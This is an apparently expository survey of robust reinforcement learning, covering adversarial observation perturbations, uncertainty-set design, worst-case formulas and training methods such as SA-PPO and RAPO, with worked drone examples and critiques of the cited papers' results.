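A robot with a faulty sensor chooses its actions from a false reading of its state, but the true state still determines what happens next. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard model of this setting, the state-adversarial MDP described earlier. The adversary picks the false reading $\hat s$ from a set $B(s)$. In theory, $B(s)$ can be any set that suits the task, such as all positions within a GPS receiver's known error. In experiments, it is usually an $L_\infty$ ball, which lets each component of the reading be wrong by up to the same amount $\epsilon$.

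### What a false reading can do

For a fixed policy, the worst-case value satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right].$$

The minimum is over readings, and $P$ stays at its true value. The adversary can only make the policy take an action in $s$ that it would normally take in some other state, so the next state is always one the real system can reach. At cruising height, no false reading can make the drone crash in one step, however large the ball is, although false altitude readings could make it fly into the ground over many steps.

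The readings themselves can still be impossible. If the ball allows an error of 0.1 metres in the drone's position reading, the reading may be 0.1 metres too high at one step and 0.1 metres too low at the next. With steps of 0.02 seconds, this looks like a fall at 10 metres per second, while the velocity reading may show the drone hovering. A miscalibrated sensor would more likely give a steady offset.

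A policy with memory can use such contradictions. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world in which an adversary could shift the agent's observed position by one square. Under attack, a policy that was optimal without the adversary repeatedly fell into a trap. A policy with memory, computed against a fixed adversary of this kind, earned close to the maximum reward. Without memory, there may be no policy that is best in every state, and acting at random can beat every deterministic policy. In a three-state example from the 2020 work, the adversary makes states that need different actions look like one another. The policy that is optimal without an adversary then earns nothing, but one that acts at random still earns some reward because its actions do not depend on the observation.

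Finding the worst adversary for a fixed policy is easier, because it is an ordinary MDP. The adversary's action is the false reading, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained neural networks as adversaries in this way and compared them with random errors from the same ball. They tested PPO and SA-PPO, a version of PPO that penalises the policy for changing its action when the reading moves within the ball:

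| Robot (radius) | PPO, no error | PPO, random | PPO, adversary | SA-PPO, no error | SA-PPO, random | SA-PPO, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 | 3,705 | 2,710 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 | 4,487 | 4,867 | 2,908 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 | 4,292 | 4,986 | 2,511 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,028 |

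On Ant, random errors reduced PPO's return by about 7 per cent, while the adversary made the robot move backwards. For ordinary sensor noise, SA-PPO is the better choice on Hopper and Walker2d but the worse one on HalfCheetah, where its return under random errors is a third lower than PPO's. The small gap on Ant means little, since each figure averages 50 episodes with high variance. SA-PPO looks over-conservative on HalfCheetah, but the ball is not the only cause. A policy with memory, trained against a learned adversary in the same ball and with a similar penalty, achieved a return of 6,157 on HalfCheetah without errors and 4,806 under the strongest attack.

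### One radius for eleven readings

The units problem also returns. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has eleven readings: the height and angle of its torso, three joint angles, and six velocities. Chen and colleagues took a policy trained with PPO and added a constant error to one reading at a time. Without errors, its average return over 20 episodes was 3,547.9. Four of the readings gave these results:

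| Error | Torso angle | Torso height | Vertical velocity | Torso angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,580.5 | 3,282.5 | 3,435.4 | 3,475.6 |
| 0.2 | 3,575.7 | 2,169.2 | 3,035.1 | 3,395.5 |
| 0.3 | 3,468.9 | 1,501.0 | 1,967.7 | 1,627.0 |
| 0.4 | 3,583.8 | 1,093.8 | 994.7 | 414.6 |

An error of 0.4 in the torso angle made no real difference, while the same error in the torso's angular velocity cut the return by 88 per cent. An $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.4 sets the same limit on both errors. Which reading is most sensitive also depends on the size of the error. At 0.2, an error in height does the most damage and one in angular velocity does little, but at 0.4 an error in angular velocity does the most. Stretching the ball by a fixed factor in each direction would therefore not match the policy's sensitivity at every error size.

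In the simulator's own units, 0.4 means 40 centimetres of height, 23 degrees of tilt, or 23 degrees per second of rotation. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they rescaled the readings first. Zhang and colleagues applied the ball to normalised readings in their 2020 experiments on simulated robots. Normalising usually means dividing each reading by its standard deviation during operation, which removes the dependence on units. But how much a quantity varies is a poor guide to how badly a sensor measures it. If a drone's altitude varies by 30 metres and its tilt by 0.1 radians, a radius of 0.1 allows an error of 3 metres in altitude but only 0.6 degrees in tilt. The altimeter may be accurate to a few centimetres, while the tilt sensor may be off by two degrees.

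The radius often has no connection to a sensor either. The 2020 experiments used 0.05 for Walker2d and 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm. Chen and colleagues object that authors often choose the radius by trial and error, and that the same radius can cause a trivial loss for one policy and a ruinous one for another.

### Widths set by a tolerated loss

Their alternative is the performance-degradation non-uniform uncertainty set (PD-NUUS). It gives each reading $i$ its own width $r_i(s)$, which also depends on the state:

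$$B_r(s)=\left\{\hat s:\;|\hat s_i-s_i|\le r_i(s)\;\text{ for every } i\right\}.$$

A robot about to fall can thus have narrower widths than one standing firmly. The designer chooses a tolerated loss $\beta$ in discounted return. The method then tries to maximize the sum of the widths, averaged over the states that the policy visits, while keeping the loss from the worst readings at or below $\beta$.

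An exact solution is out of reach, because false readings change which states the policy visits. Chen and colleagues use the states visited without errors instead, and add a penalty of strength $\alpha$ on readings that change the policy's actions a lot. After some further approximations, the widths have an explicit formula:

$$r_i(s)=\frac{\kappa-|g_i(s)|}{M_i(s)}.$$

$g_i(s)$ measures how quickly the quality of the chosen action changes with reading $i$, and $M_i(s)$ is a bound on the curvature of that effect, including the penalty. The number $\kappa$ is the same in every state and grows with $\beta$. The margin for a reading is wide where the policy barely reacts to it and narrow where a small error leads to a much worse action.

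The tests covered three simulated robots, four training algorithms and four values of $\beta$, for 48 settings in total. In each setting, Chen and colleagues applied four methods of choosing false readings and recorded the largest loss. This loss stayed within $\beta$ in 37 settings (77 per cent) and within $1.25\beta$ in 41 (85 per cent). In the worst cases it was about three times $\beta$, and five of the eleven settings where it exceeded $\beta$ used the highest tolerance, 40. Even so, $\beta$ predicted the loss much better than a radius did. On HalfCheetah, an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 0.2 caused losses of between 11.6 and 399.2 depending on the algorithm, while PD-NUUS with $\beta=40$ caused losses of between 22.4 and 44.4.

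This control depends on $\alpha$, which must be set separately for each robot and policy. For one Hopper policy with $\beta=40$, the chosen $\alpha$ of 0.0075 gave a loss of 127.7, whereas 0.02 would have given 17.7. Without the penalty, losses were far above the tolerance in almost every case.

Discounting also makes the tolerance more lenient than it looks. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 300 steps ahead counts for 5 per cent of its value, so a fall late in an episode barely lowers the discounted return. The SA-PPO policy on Hopper lost at most 30.8 of its discounted return of 256.4 at $\beta=40$, well within the tolerance, but its total reward per episode fell from 3,203 to 1,198 under one of the attacks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the average return instead.

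The units problem partly remains, because the sum of the widths adds metres to radians. Recording height in centimetres would give height more width and the other readings less.

Chen and colleagues use the set only to evaluate finished policies and do not study its effect on training. One difficulty is that the set adapts to the policy. If a policy fails at the slightest error in angular velocity, the set allows almost no error there, so the most fragile policy is tested on the smallest errors. Two policies with the same $\beta$ therefore face different errors, and the widths of their sets are more informative than their returns about which policy is more robust.

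Chen and colleagues criticise $L_\infty$ balls for producing unrealistic perturbations, but a set defined by tolerated loss can also be unrealistic, because it measures sensitivity rather than the errors a sensor could make. On Hopper, it would tend to allow large errors in torso angle because they do no harm, even if the angle sensor were accurate to a tenth of a degree. It would allow only small errors in angular velocity, even if the gyroscope drifted by more than that. The set's widths describe how accurate each sensor needs to be, so an engineer would still have to compare them with the sensor's specifications or test records to find out whether the policy is safe. Those records could also define $B(s)$ directly, as a box with one measured error per reading. The state-adversarial theory allows this, although the box would still treat the errors as independent of one another.

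### False images that look real

A norm ball fits badly even when the observation is a camera image, whose pixel readings all have the same units. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows a street scene from a driving simulator in which each pixel may change by up to 15/255, or about 6 per cent of its range. The noise is easy to see and looks unnatural, but it doesn't move the pedestrians, whose positions matter much more for a driving policy than the noise does.

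A diffusion model can change the content of a scene when it is guided towards images that mislead the policy. In one example, the false image leaves out the pedestrians at a crossing, and in another it makes the car appear to have already passed the crossing.

Their definition of realism starts from valid states, meaning those that some policy could reach in the environment. An image is realistic if it lies within a small distance of a valid one. Nobody can list all the valid images, so Sun and colleagues estimate the distance with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary images from the environment. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unrealistic image. They define three further properties:

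- **Semantic change.** The nearest valid image shows a different situation from the true one.
- **Agreement with history.** The situation shown could have followed from what the agent has observed so far. The experiments estimate this from the distance between consecutive images.
- **Trajectory faithfulness.** The recent observations stay close to the true states. The experiments use two standard measures of visual similarity.

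The tests covered five defended policies on four Atari games, Doom and the driving simulator. Some of the defences smooth the policy's response to small changes, while others use a diffusion model to reconstruct the true image. On Freeway, one policy with a reconstruction defence kept a return between 28.5 and 30.8 under norm-bounded perturbations. The two diffusion-based versions of the attack reduced its return to 21.8 and 10.6, and their images had a reconstruction error of about 1, compared with 3.5 to 6.1 for the norm-bounded images. On Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, every defended policy ended at −14 or lower when all its images were false. The effect was weaker for two other defended policies on Freeway, whose returns never fell below 19.4, compared with 34.1 for an undefended policy that sees true images.

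These results show that defences that hold inside a norm ball can fail outside it. The evidence for realism is weaker, because the method uses the autoencoder both to guide the images and to score them, so it partly optimises for low reconstruction error.

Sun and colleagues also claim that existing methods can achieve only two of the three properties at once. Small norm-bounded changes agree with history and stay faithful to the true states, but do not alter the meaning of the scene. Removing a pedestrian alters the meaning and leaves the rest of the image intact, but contradicts the earlier frames in which the pedestrian appeared. A made-up sequence of images showing a drive past the crossing is consistent from frame to frame, but departs increasingly from the true states.

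The claim is about existing methods and does not prove that no method could do better. In a deterministic environment, though, the true history and the last action leave only one possible next state, so the first image with a different meaning must contradict them. In a stochastic environment, a false image could show something that might have happened but did not. The measurements support the claim only weakly. On Freeway, the distance between consecutive images was 0.00089 for the version that removes objects and 0.00084 for the version that invents a trajectory, with standard deviations of 0.0003 and 0.0002. The object-removing version also had the best similarity scores of all the methods, so these figures do not show the expected break in history.

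An image can also look realistic even if a fault is unlikely to produce it. Dirt, glare or a failing sensor would hardly erase a pedestrian and fill in the road behind. A deliberate attacker is a more plausible cause, so whether such an image belongs in the uncertainty set depends on whether the designer expects an attack.

For a designer who does, a pixel ball is both too wide and too narrow. It contains speckled images that no camera would produce, and it excludes a clean image of an empty crossing, because the pixels where the pedestrian stood change by far more than 6 per cent. A radius large enough to include the empty crossing would also admit images that are mostly noise. The same problem can arise when the observation consists of a few physical readings. A ball around a drone's position may include errors that reverse direction every 0.02 seconds, yet exclude a steady offset of several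 metres caused by a satellite signal bouncing off a building. Increasing the radius to cover the offset would also allow larger reversals.

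## How is a policy trained when the set is not a ball?

Norm balls describe many real disturbances badly, but the worst case inside a ball often has a simple formula. With a more realistic set, an algorithm usually has to search for the worst case. The search takes longer than using a formula and may miss the worst case, so a designer has to weigh how realistic a set is against how well an algorithm can train on it.

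### The worst case as a formula

Write a perturbed distribution as $\bar p_{s,a}+u$, where the entries of $u$ sum to zero and $\lVert u\rVert_2\le\beta$. Let $v$ hold the values of all states, and let $\bar v$ be their plain average. Because the entries of $u$ sum to zero, subtracting $\bar v$ from every value doesn't change $u^\top v$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$u^\top v=u^\top(v-\bar v\mathbf 1)\ge-\beta\,\lVert v-\bar v\mathbf 1\rVert_2,$$

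with equality when $u$ points directly against $v-\bar v\mathbf 1$. If we ignore the rule that probabilities cannot be negative, the robust Bellman equation becomes

$$V(s)=\max_a\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar p_{s,a}(s')V(s')-\gamma\beta_{s,a}\lVert v-\bar v\mathbf 1\rVert_2\right].$$

The inner minimisation is now a penalty equal to the radius times the norm of the centred value vector. That norm measures how widely the values are spread, and a learner can compute it once per pass and use it for every state and action. Other norms give other measures of spread. For an $L_1$ ball, the measure is half the gap between the highest and lowest values, which gives the deduction in the earlier drone example.

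Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare how the work per policy update grows with the number of states $S$ and actions $A$. The last column applies their formulas to 100 states and five actions, ignoring constants:

| Uncertainty set | Growth | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (one model) | $S^2A$ | 1 |
| $L_p$ ball, (s,a)- or s-rectangular | $S^2A$ | 1 |
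| Other convex set, (s,a)-rectangular | $S^4A$ | 10,000 |
| Other convex set, s-rectangular | $S^4A^3$ | 250,000 |

In experiments, robust updates were about a hundred times faster with the formulas than with earlier methods, a speedup that can determine whether robust training is possible.

The formula has the same faults as the ball, though. The smallest $L_2$ ball that allows the drone to sink twice as often has a radius of 0.141. The four values (0, 8, 10, 10) average 7, so the centred vector is (−7, 1, 3, 3), its norm is 8.25 and the penalty is 1.17. Flying on is then worth 8.63, and the drone aborts. The worst distribution puts 12 per cent on "crash" and makes "low" less likely than before, because its value of 8 is above the average.

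Ignoring non-negativity can make this worse. Suppose the state space also includes "docked", a state worth 15 that the drone cannot reach in one step. The penalty rises to 1.54 because the formula lowers the probability of "docked" from 0 to −0.083. Kumar and colleagues concede that the simplified set "may include absurd models" and lead to needless caution, but they consider it suitable for learning without a model.

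The penalty also may not change the best policy. If every state-action pair has the same radius, every action in every state receives the same penalty, which lowers all returns equally in a task that never ends. The ball changes the best policy only if radii differ, episodes can end, or the non-negativity rule limits the adversary.

### Robustness and regularisation

A regulariser is a penalty that discourages solutions which depend too heavily on the training conditions. The formula above shows that guarding against a ball of models is the same as adding a particular regulariser. Under an s-rectangular $L_2$ ball, the penalty is also multiplied by $\lVert\pi(\cdot\mid s)\rVert_2$, the norm of the action probabilities. This factor is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for an even mix of two actions, so the penalty favours randomised policies.

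The exact penalty depends on which perturbations the set allows. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) describes a version by Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) in which the perturbations need not sum to zero, so the penalty uses $\lVert v\rVert_2$ without centring. For the drone's four states, the penalty would be 2.30 instead of 1.17. Adding 100 to every value would raise it to about 30, even though the differences between the states would not change.

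### What general sets cost

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved that finding the robust value of even one fixed policy is NP-hard when the set can have any shape. This means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm. Researchers usually enlarge the set to its rectangular hull, which makes dynamic programming possible again but brings back models such as the pendulum whose rod changes length with the direction of its swing.

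Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding a good policy is NP-hard even when the set is a finite list of models. A designer can evaluate a given policy in each model, but finding a policy that does well across all of them is hard, even if its error is allowed to be as large as $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and costs between 0 and 1 per step, this is an error of about 3.6 in a total discounted cost that ranges from 0 to 10.

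A similar result holds for (s,a)-rectangular transitions combined with a list of cost functions. Training a robot to respect several safety limits at once is a problem of this type, and even deciding whether any policy meets all the limits is NP-hard. These are worst-case results, so a particular robot may still be easy to train, but no general method can guarantee that.

### A convex programme in each state

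If the set is rectangular and convex, a solver can find the worst case for each state-action pair separately. The designer writes what is known about the next state as constraints, the solver minimises $\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')$ under them, and the Bellman update uses the result. The minimisation and update repeat until the values converge.

For the drone, the constraints might be that $p$ is a probability distribution, that it lies within $L_1$ distance 0.2 of the nominal one, and that $p(\text{crash})=0$. The solver then returns a worst case of 9.6. For the drone that has just released its parcel, the designer can add the constraint $p(\text{low})\le0.1$, so that it sinks no more often than before, and the worst case rises to 9.8. The constraints on crashing and sinking remove faults that needed different remedies earlier, and neither makes the problem much harder to solve.

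The difficulty is the number of problems to solve. Iyengar's test case, with 500 states, ten actions and about 150 passes, would require solving about 750,000 problems. The method also needs a table of states, so it can't be applied directly to continuous control.

### Gradients under the worst model

Policy gradient methods need only a way to find the worst model for the current policy, often called an oracle. They repeat three steps:

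1. Find the model in the set that gives the current policy its lowest return.
2. Compute how small changes to the policy would affect its return under that model.
3. Change the policy slightly in the best direction, keeping its action probabilities valid.

The set can have any shape that the oracle can search. Wang, Ho and Petrik claimed in 2023 that exact updates of this kind lead to a near-optimal policy for general sets. Their argument used subgradient dominance, the property that if a policy is far from optimal, some small change would improve it. Kitamura and colleagues show that the property can fail with just two models.

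In their example, an agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with probability 0.45 each, and otherwise in a third state, which costs 1 to leave. Under model A, action $a_1$ leads from either of the first two states to state 1. Action $a_2$ leaves an agent in state 2 where it is, but sends an agent in state 1 to the costly state. Model B swaps the roles of states 1 and 2. An agent that always takes $a_1$ never returns to the costly state, so its worst-case cost is 0.1, compared with 0.505 for an agent that always takes $a_2$.

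Suppose the second agent takes $a_1$ one per cent of the time in state 1. Under model A, its cost falls slightly, to 0.5046. Under model B, the change moves the agent out of a safe state and raises its cost to about 0.577, so the adversary picks B. The same small change in state 2 fails under model A, and changing both states a little fails under both models. Only a large change helps, so a gradient method with small steps stays near a policy with five times the cost of the best one.

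Kitamura and colleagues also show that the method works under either of two conditions, provided that every state is a possible starting state. The first is that each policy has only one worst-case transition model. The second is that each policy has a worst-case model that gives every action at least as high a cost as its other worst-case models do. The second condition holds for (s,a)-rectangular sets and the factor sets of Goyal and Grand-Clement, but whether it holds for s-rectangular sets is an open question. However, the guaranteed bound on the number of updates includes the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ for $\gamma=0.99$.

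Penalizing the adversary for its distance from the nominal model can make the worst model unique. If the set is convex and the penalty is large enough, this restores the guarantee even if the set is not rectangular. But a large penalty also keeps the adversary close to the nominal model, so the policy gets less protection.

The counterexample means that a stalled training run is no evidence of a good robust policy. Gradient methods may still be useful in practice, since neural-network training has no guarantee of finding the best policy even without an adversary. With a short list of simulators, a designer can start training from several different policies and compare each trained policy's worst return across the simulators.

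### One budget for the whole model

*Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) drops rectangularity but keeps the norm bound. It uses a single limit for the perturbations of all state-action pairs together, $\lVert P-\bar P\rVert_p\le\beta$. A rectangular set lets every pair reach its own limit at the same time, much as a cube includes corners that lie outside the ball inscribed in it. In ten dimensions, the ball fills only 0.25 per cent of the cube.

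The key step is to divide the budget $\beta$ among the pairs. Each division gives an ordinary rectangular ball, and the whole set is the union of these balls. In each ball, the worst model moves every distribution in the same direction, by an amount that depends on the pair's share. The search therefore only has to find one direction and one division of the budget.

The robust return equals the nominal return minus a penalty $\lambda^*$, which is the solution of $F(\lambda)=\lambda$ for a function $F$ built from nominal quantities. The algorithm guesses a value of $\lambda$, raises it if $F(\lambda)>\lambda$ and lowers it otherwise, halving the remaining range each time. (The lemma behind this step has the inequality the wrong way round, but the algorithm has it right.)

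Evaluating $F$ requires another maximisation, over non-negative vectors, which is hard for general matrices. For $p=2$, the algorithm approximates it from eigenvectors, with computation that grows like $S^3A^3$. Kumar and colleagues show that the usual NP-hardness proof does not apply to their sets, but this doesn't prove that the problem is easy to solve exactly. Their guarantee for improving the policy relies on the 2023 claim that Kitamura and colleagues refuted, so the guarantee is now unproven, although the counterexample uses a different kind of set.

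A single budget suits faults that rarely happen together, but is much less suited to one cause that affects many state-action pairs at once. For example, including a heavier payload that moves 0.1 of probability from "level" to "low" in each of 1,000 pairs requires a total $L_2$ budget of 4.47. Two distributions are at most 1.41 apart, so the same budget could also replace the dynamics of ten pairs completely. Kumar and colleagues avoid such replacements by assuming a radius small enough to keep every probability non-negative, but that radius is also too small to include the payload.

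### Adversaries that choose among simulators

In continuous control, a network can act as the adversary, as in RARL, where it applies forces to the robot. M2TD3 instead searches for harmful physical parameters within fixed ranges, though a network can choose such parameters too. If the network's output is between −1 and 1, scaling it to the permitted range keeps the adversary inside the set. This works for any set with a simple description in terms of parameters, but the network may not find the worst point.

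*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, published in April 2026, avoids part of this search by reweighting the outcomes of several simulators. Its method, RAPO, starts with an ensemble of deterministic simulators that have different masses, friction coefficients and other parameters. Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy collects data in the nominal environment.
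2. For each recorded state and action, the simulators supply a sample of possible next states.
3. A network predicts $\eta$, the inverse of the number $\lambda$ in the formula for KL balls. RAPO adjusts $\eta$ to fit the KL budget and computes a pessimistic value for the sample.
4. The policy trains on these values with PPO.
5. RAPO gives more weight to the simulators in which the policy does badly.

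The last step gives simulator $k$ a weight proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$, where $\rho_k$ is its original weight, $h_k$ is the average value of the next states it produces, and $\beta$ depends on a second KL budget. Suppose three simulators, with a light, a normal and a heavy payload, start with equal weights and give average values of 10, 9 and 6. With $\beta=0.5$, their weights become 10, 16 and 74 per cent, a KL divergence of about 0.35 from the original weights.

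As noted earlier, a KL ball around one deterministic simulator contains only that simulator. Using an ensemble solves this problem. It also makes each transition realistic, because every next state comes from some physically consistent model. But the reweighting happens at each step, so the payload can be heavy at one step and light at the next.

The RAPO paper argues that methods which search a finite list of models miss the models in between, and that RAPO's formula does not. The claim about RAPO seems too strong, because reweighting an ensemble of simulators cannot produce a next state that none of them reaches. The paper's analysis also includes an error due to the ensemble's finite size, and halving that error takes four times as many simulators.

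In one experiment, a simulated drone had to move a payload on a cable along a set path. The training payloads weighed up to 0.25 kilograms, on cables up to 0.5 metres long. The harder test used a 0.5-kilogram payload and a one-metre cable, with random forces up to twice as strong.

| Method | Crashes in harder test | Error in harder test (cm) | Error in training conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
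| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| EPOpt (trains on the worst sampled models) | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The errors cover only flights that did not crash, which makes the methods that crashed most look more accurate, so RAPO's lead in accuracy may be larger than it appears. The crash rates are less certain. The paper reports 20 flights per method, but 20 flights cannot produce crash rates of 12 or 16 per cent. A method with no crashes in 20 flights could also have a true crash rate of up to 14 per cent.

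On Walker2d, RAPO performed similarly to PPO near the nominal settings and better than the other methods at the extremes. Removing either the predicted $\eta$ or the reweighting of simulators lowered its returns, and removing both lowered them most.

### A penalty on the parameters of a model

Zhang, Wang and Boedecker carry the regularisation approach over to continuous states, where the vector of all state values is infinitely long. They let the parameters $w$ of a transition model vary, instead of the probabilities themselves. For an $L_2$ ball of radius $\alpha$ around the nominal parameters $\bar w$, their penalty is

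$$\alpha\int\left\lVert\nabla_wP(s'\mid s,a;\bar w)\,V(s')\right\rVert_2ds'.$$

The gradient measures how a small change in the parameters changes the probability of each next state. Because the norm is inside the integral, the adversary can in effect choose different parameters for each next state, whereas a single model must use the same parameters for all of them. Suppose every next state has the same value $c$, and $w$ is the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Changing $w$ then can't change the expected value, but the penalty is still about $0.8\,\alpha c/\sigma$. It would be zero if the norm were outside the integral.

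They also propose a set that adapts to the policy. They measure how strongly the value of the next state depends on each parameter, then allow larger changes in the more sensitive ones. If friction in two directions affects the value in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, the permitted changes have the same ratio. Russel and colleagues' weighted balls instead allow smaller changes in harmful directions. Neither rule accounts for how likely a change is, so realism still depends on the parameters and ranges the designer picks.

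In the version without a learned model, the parameters are simply the mean and covariance of a Gaussian around the recorded next state. The set is therefore a ball or an ellipse around next states and their spread, not a range of masses or friction coefficients. Zhang and colleagues added it to soft actor-critic and tested the policies under changed physics. These are some of the average returns over the tested range of one parameter:

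| Task and changed parameter | No penalty | $L_2$ ball | Adaptive set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up, pole mass | 155 | 160 | 193 |
| Walker standing, thigh length | 487 | 511 | 506 |
| Walker standing, joint damping | 607 | 528 | 515 |
| Four-legged walking, ground friction | 684 | 768 | 970 |

The adaptive set had the best average rank of six methods on each of these three tasks, but its lead was small on the walker. Policies for a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, were then trained using only the nominal simulator. In 50 trials per method, the policy trained with the adaptive set stood as well as it had in simulation, while the policy trained without it failed to stand up. Neither policy walked well on the real robot, although the adaptive one moved all four legs.

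### Robustness added after training

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, June 2026) leaves a trained policy unchanged and adds a pessimistic planner when the policy acts. The policy comes from MBPO, an algorithm that also learns a model of the environment. At each step, the planner considers action sequences close to the policy's own choices and simulates them in the learned model. After every predicted step, it moves the predicted state a short distance in the direction that lowers its value. It refines the plan over seven rounds, carries out the first action and then plans again.

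The designer can therefore choose or change the uncertainty set after training. Herremans and colleagues use an $L_2$ ball around the predicted state, which has the familiar problem of mixing units. The method only needs a way to move any state that leaves the set back into it, so a box with a separate, measured width for each reading would work as well.

The tests used Reacher and Hopper, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per policy. The planner reduced the loss of return under changes in mass, friction, damping and gearing, though the paper gives the returns only as curves. Planning without the adversarial shifts often brought no improvement on Hopper and only part of the gain on Reacher, so the shifts appear to matter. The planner stops looking ahead where an ensemble of learned models disagrees, and without this rule its return on Reacher fell below that of the original policy.

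The planner is also slow. On an RTX 4090, a fast consumer graphics card, each decision took 0.015 seconds on Reacher and 0.09 seconds on Hopper. Reacher needs a decision every 0.02 seconds and Hopper every 0.008 seconds, so only Reacher could run in real time. The Hopper timing used 20-step plans, while the listed settings use 40.

### When the adversary is too weak

The robust value is the minimum return over the whole set, so any model an adversary finds gives a return at or above it. A poor search therefore makes a policy look more robust than it is. During training, it also makes the policy less cautious, and the resulting higher nominal return is easy to mistake for a solution to over-conservatism.

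Random sampling is an especially weak test in high dimensions. In a 1,000-dimensional $L_2$ ball with a linear loss, the most harmful of 1,000 random directions typically causes only about a tenth of the worst-case loss. In Kumar and colleagues' 2025 experiments, random sampling also found much smaller losses than the algorithm that divides the budget, given equal computing time. A general-purpose optimiser found slightly larger losses than that algorithm on average, but sometimes got stuck at a much smaller one.

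Comparisons between sets can be biased because we can often compute the worst case in a ball exactly, but usually have to search for it in a realistic set. If the policy loses less in the realistic set, the reason may be that the set leaves out impossible dynamics or that the search missed some possible ones. The planner of Herremans and colleagues has a related weakness, since its adversary looks for states with a low value under nominal conditions, which may not be the worst states under continued perturbations.

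The basic check is to freeze the finished policy and train new adversaries against it, from several random starts and for longer than in the original training. Their losses should level off at similar values. If there are only two or three parameters, a designer can also test a grid of settings. If any grid point gives a lower return than the trained adversary found, the adversary is too weak.

Enlarging the set is another way to check the adversary's search. The larger set contains every model in the smaller one, so the true worst-case return cannot rise, and a clear rise in the measured return means the search has failed. Another test is a small problem with a known solution, such as a ball, where an explicit formula gives the worst case. An adversary that cannot match the formula there is unlikely to do better on a more complicated set.

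For KL balls, the formula with $\eta$ gives a lower bound on the true worst-case value for any positive $\eta$, as long as the nominal average is exact. For the drone, half the best $\eta$ gives about 9.54 and twice the best $\eta$ gives about 9.53, instead of 9.60. An adversary can have missed the true worst case by at most the gap between this bound and the lowest return it has found. With only a few sampled next states, however, the formula tends to overestimate the value, because a small sample often misses rare bad outcomes.

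## What happens when the real system lies outside the set?

The checks above can show whether an adversary has found the worst dynamics in a set, but not whether the set contains the dynamics of the real system. If it doesn't, the real return can be lower than the robust value. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues point out in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) that the guarantee covers only the variations the adversary can produce.

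The main objection to realism constraints is that they may exclude the real system. The policy has no guarantee against any model that the designer removes as implausible, and the designer judges plausibility with the same simulator or data that may be wrong. In the ideal case that Ma and Huang describe, the set contains only the true dynamics. Trimming a norm ball brings it closer to this ideal only if the true dynamics remain in it.

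### A failure that the simulator omits

Suppose the drone's route crosses a cable that is missing from the simulator's map. On the step that passes the cable, the drone hits it with probability 0.08, and hitting it also counts as a crash. The true distribution over "crash", "low", "level" and "high" is then (0.08, 0.1, 0.72, 0.1), and flying on is worth 9.0.

The simulator gives "crash" zero probability, so every set restricted to its support excludes the true dynamics. Under the restricted $L_1$ ball, flying on has a worst-case value of at least 9.6, which exceeds the 9.2 for aborting, so the robust policy flies on when it should abort. The adjacent set of Hwang and Hong fails in the same way, because no action in the simulator leads to a crash from this height. The unrestricted $L_1$ ball of radius 0.2 contains the true dynamics, which are 0.16 from the nominal distribution, and its policy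 aborts, which is correct here.

However, the ball covers such a failure only up to its radius. If the probability of hitting the cable is 0.15, the true distribution is 0.3 from the nominal one, and flying on is worth 8.3, less than the ball's lower bound of 8.8. With the ball, the drone also aborts where there is no cable, which lowers the expected return by 0.6 each time under the nominal model. If the crash probability at a cable is 0.08, aborting everywhere is better on average only if at least three quarters of these decisions occur at a cable. If hitting the cable were certain, about 6 per cent would be enough. The ball doesn't contain a certain crash either, so its policy would be safe in that case only because aborting happened to be the right action.

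Some failures lie outside both sets. If the landing gear jams when the drone aborts, neither set includes the damage, because the model treats aborting as a fixed reward. A delay between command and movement is also hard to include, because the next state then depends on an earlier action. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues tested their strongest online and offline robust methods, both designed for errors in observations, on a simulated hopping robot, and delay alone cut the score by about two thirds.

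Testing a policy in the simulator it was trained in cannot reveal that the real system lies outside the set. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes policies for walking robots that work well in simulation even though they were trained with the wrong parameter ranges. If the simulated masses are too high, the policy may hold the body so high that the real robot tips over. If the simulated friction is too high, the policy relies on grip that the real floor does not provide.

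A small error in coverage need not be disastrous. If the true dynamics of every state-action pair lie within an $L_1$ distance $d$ of one model in the set, and rewards are between 0 and 1, the return can fall below the robust value by at most

$$\frac{\gamma d}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$
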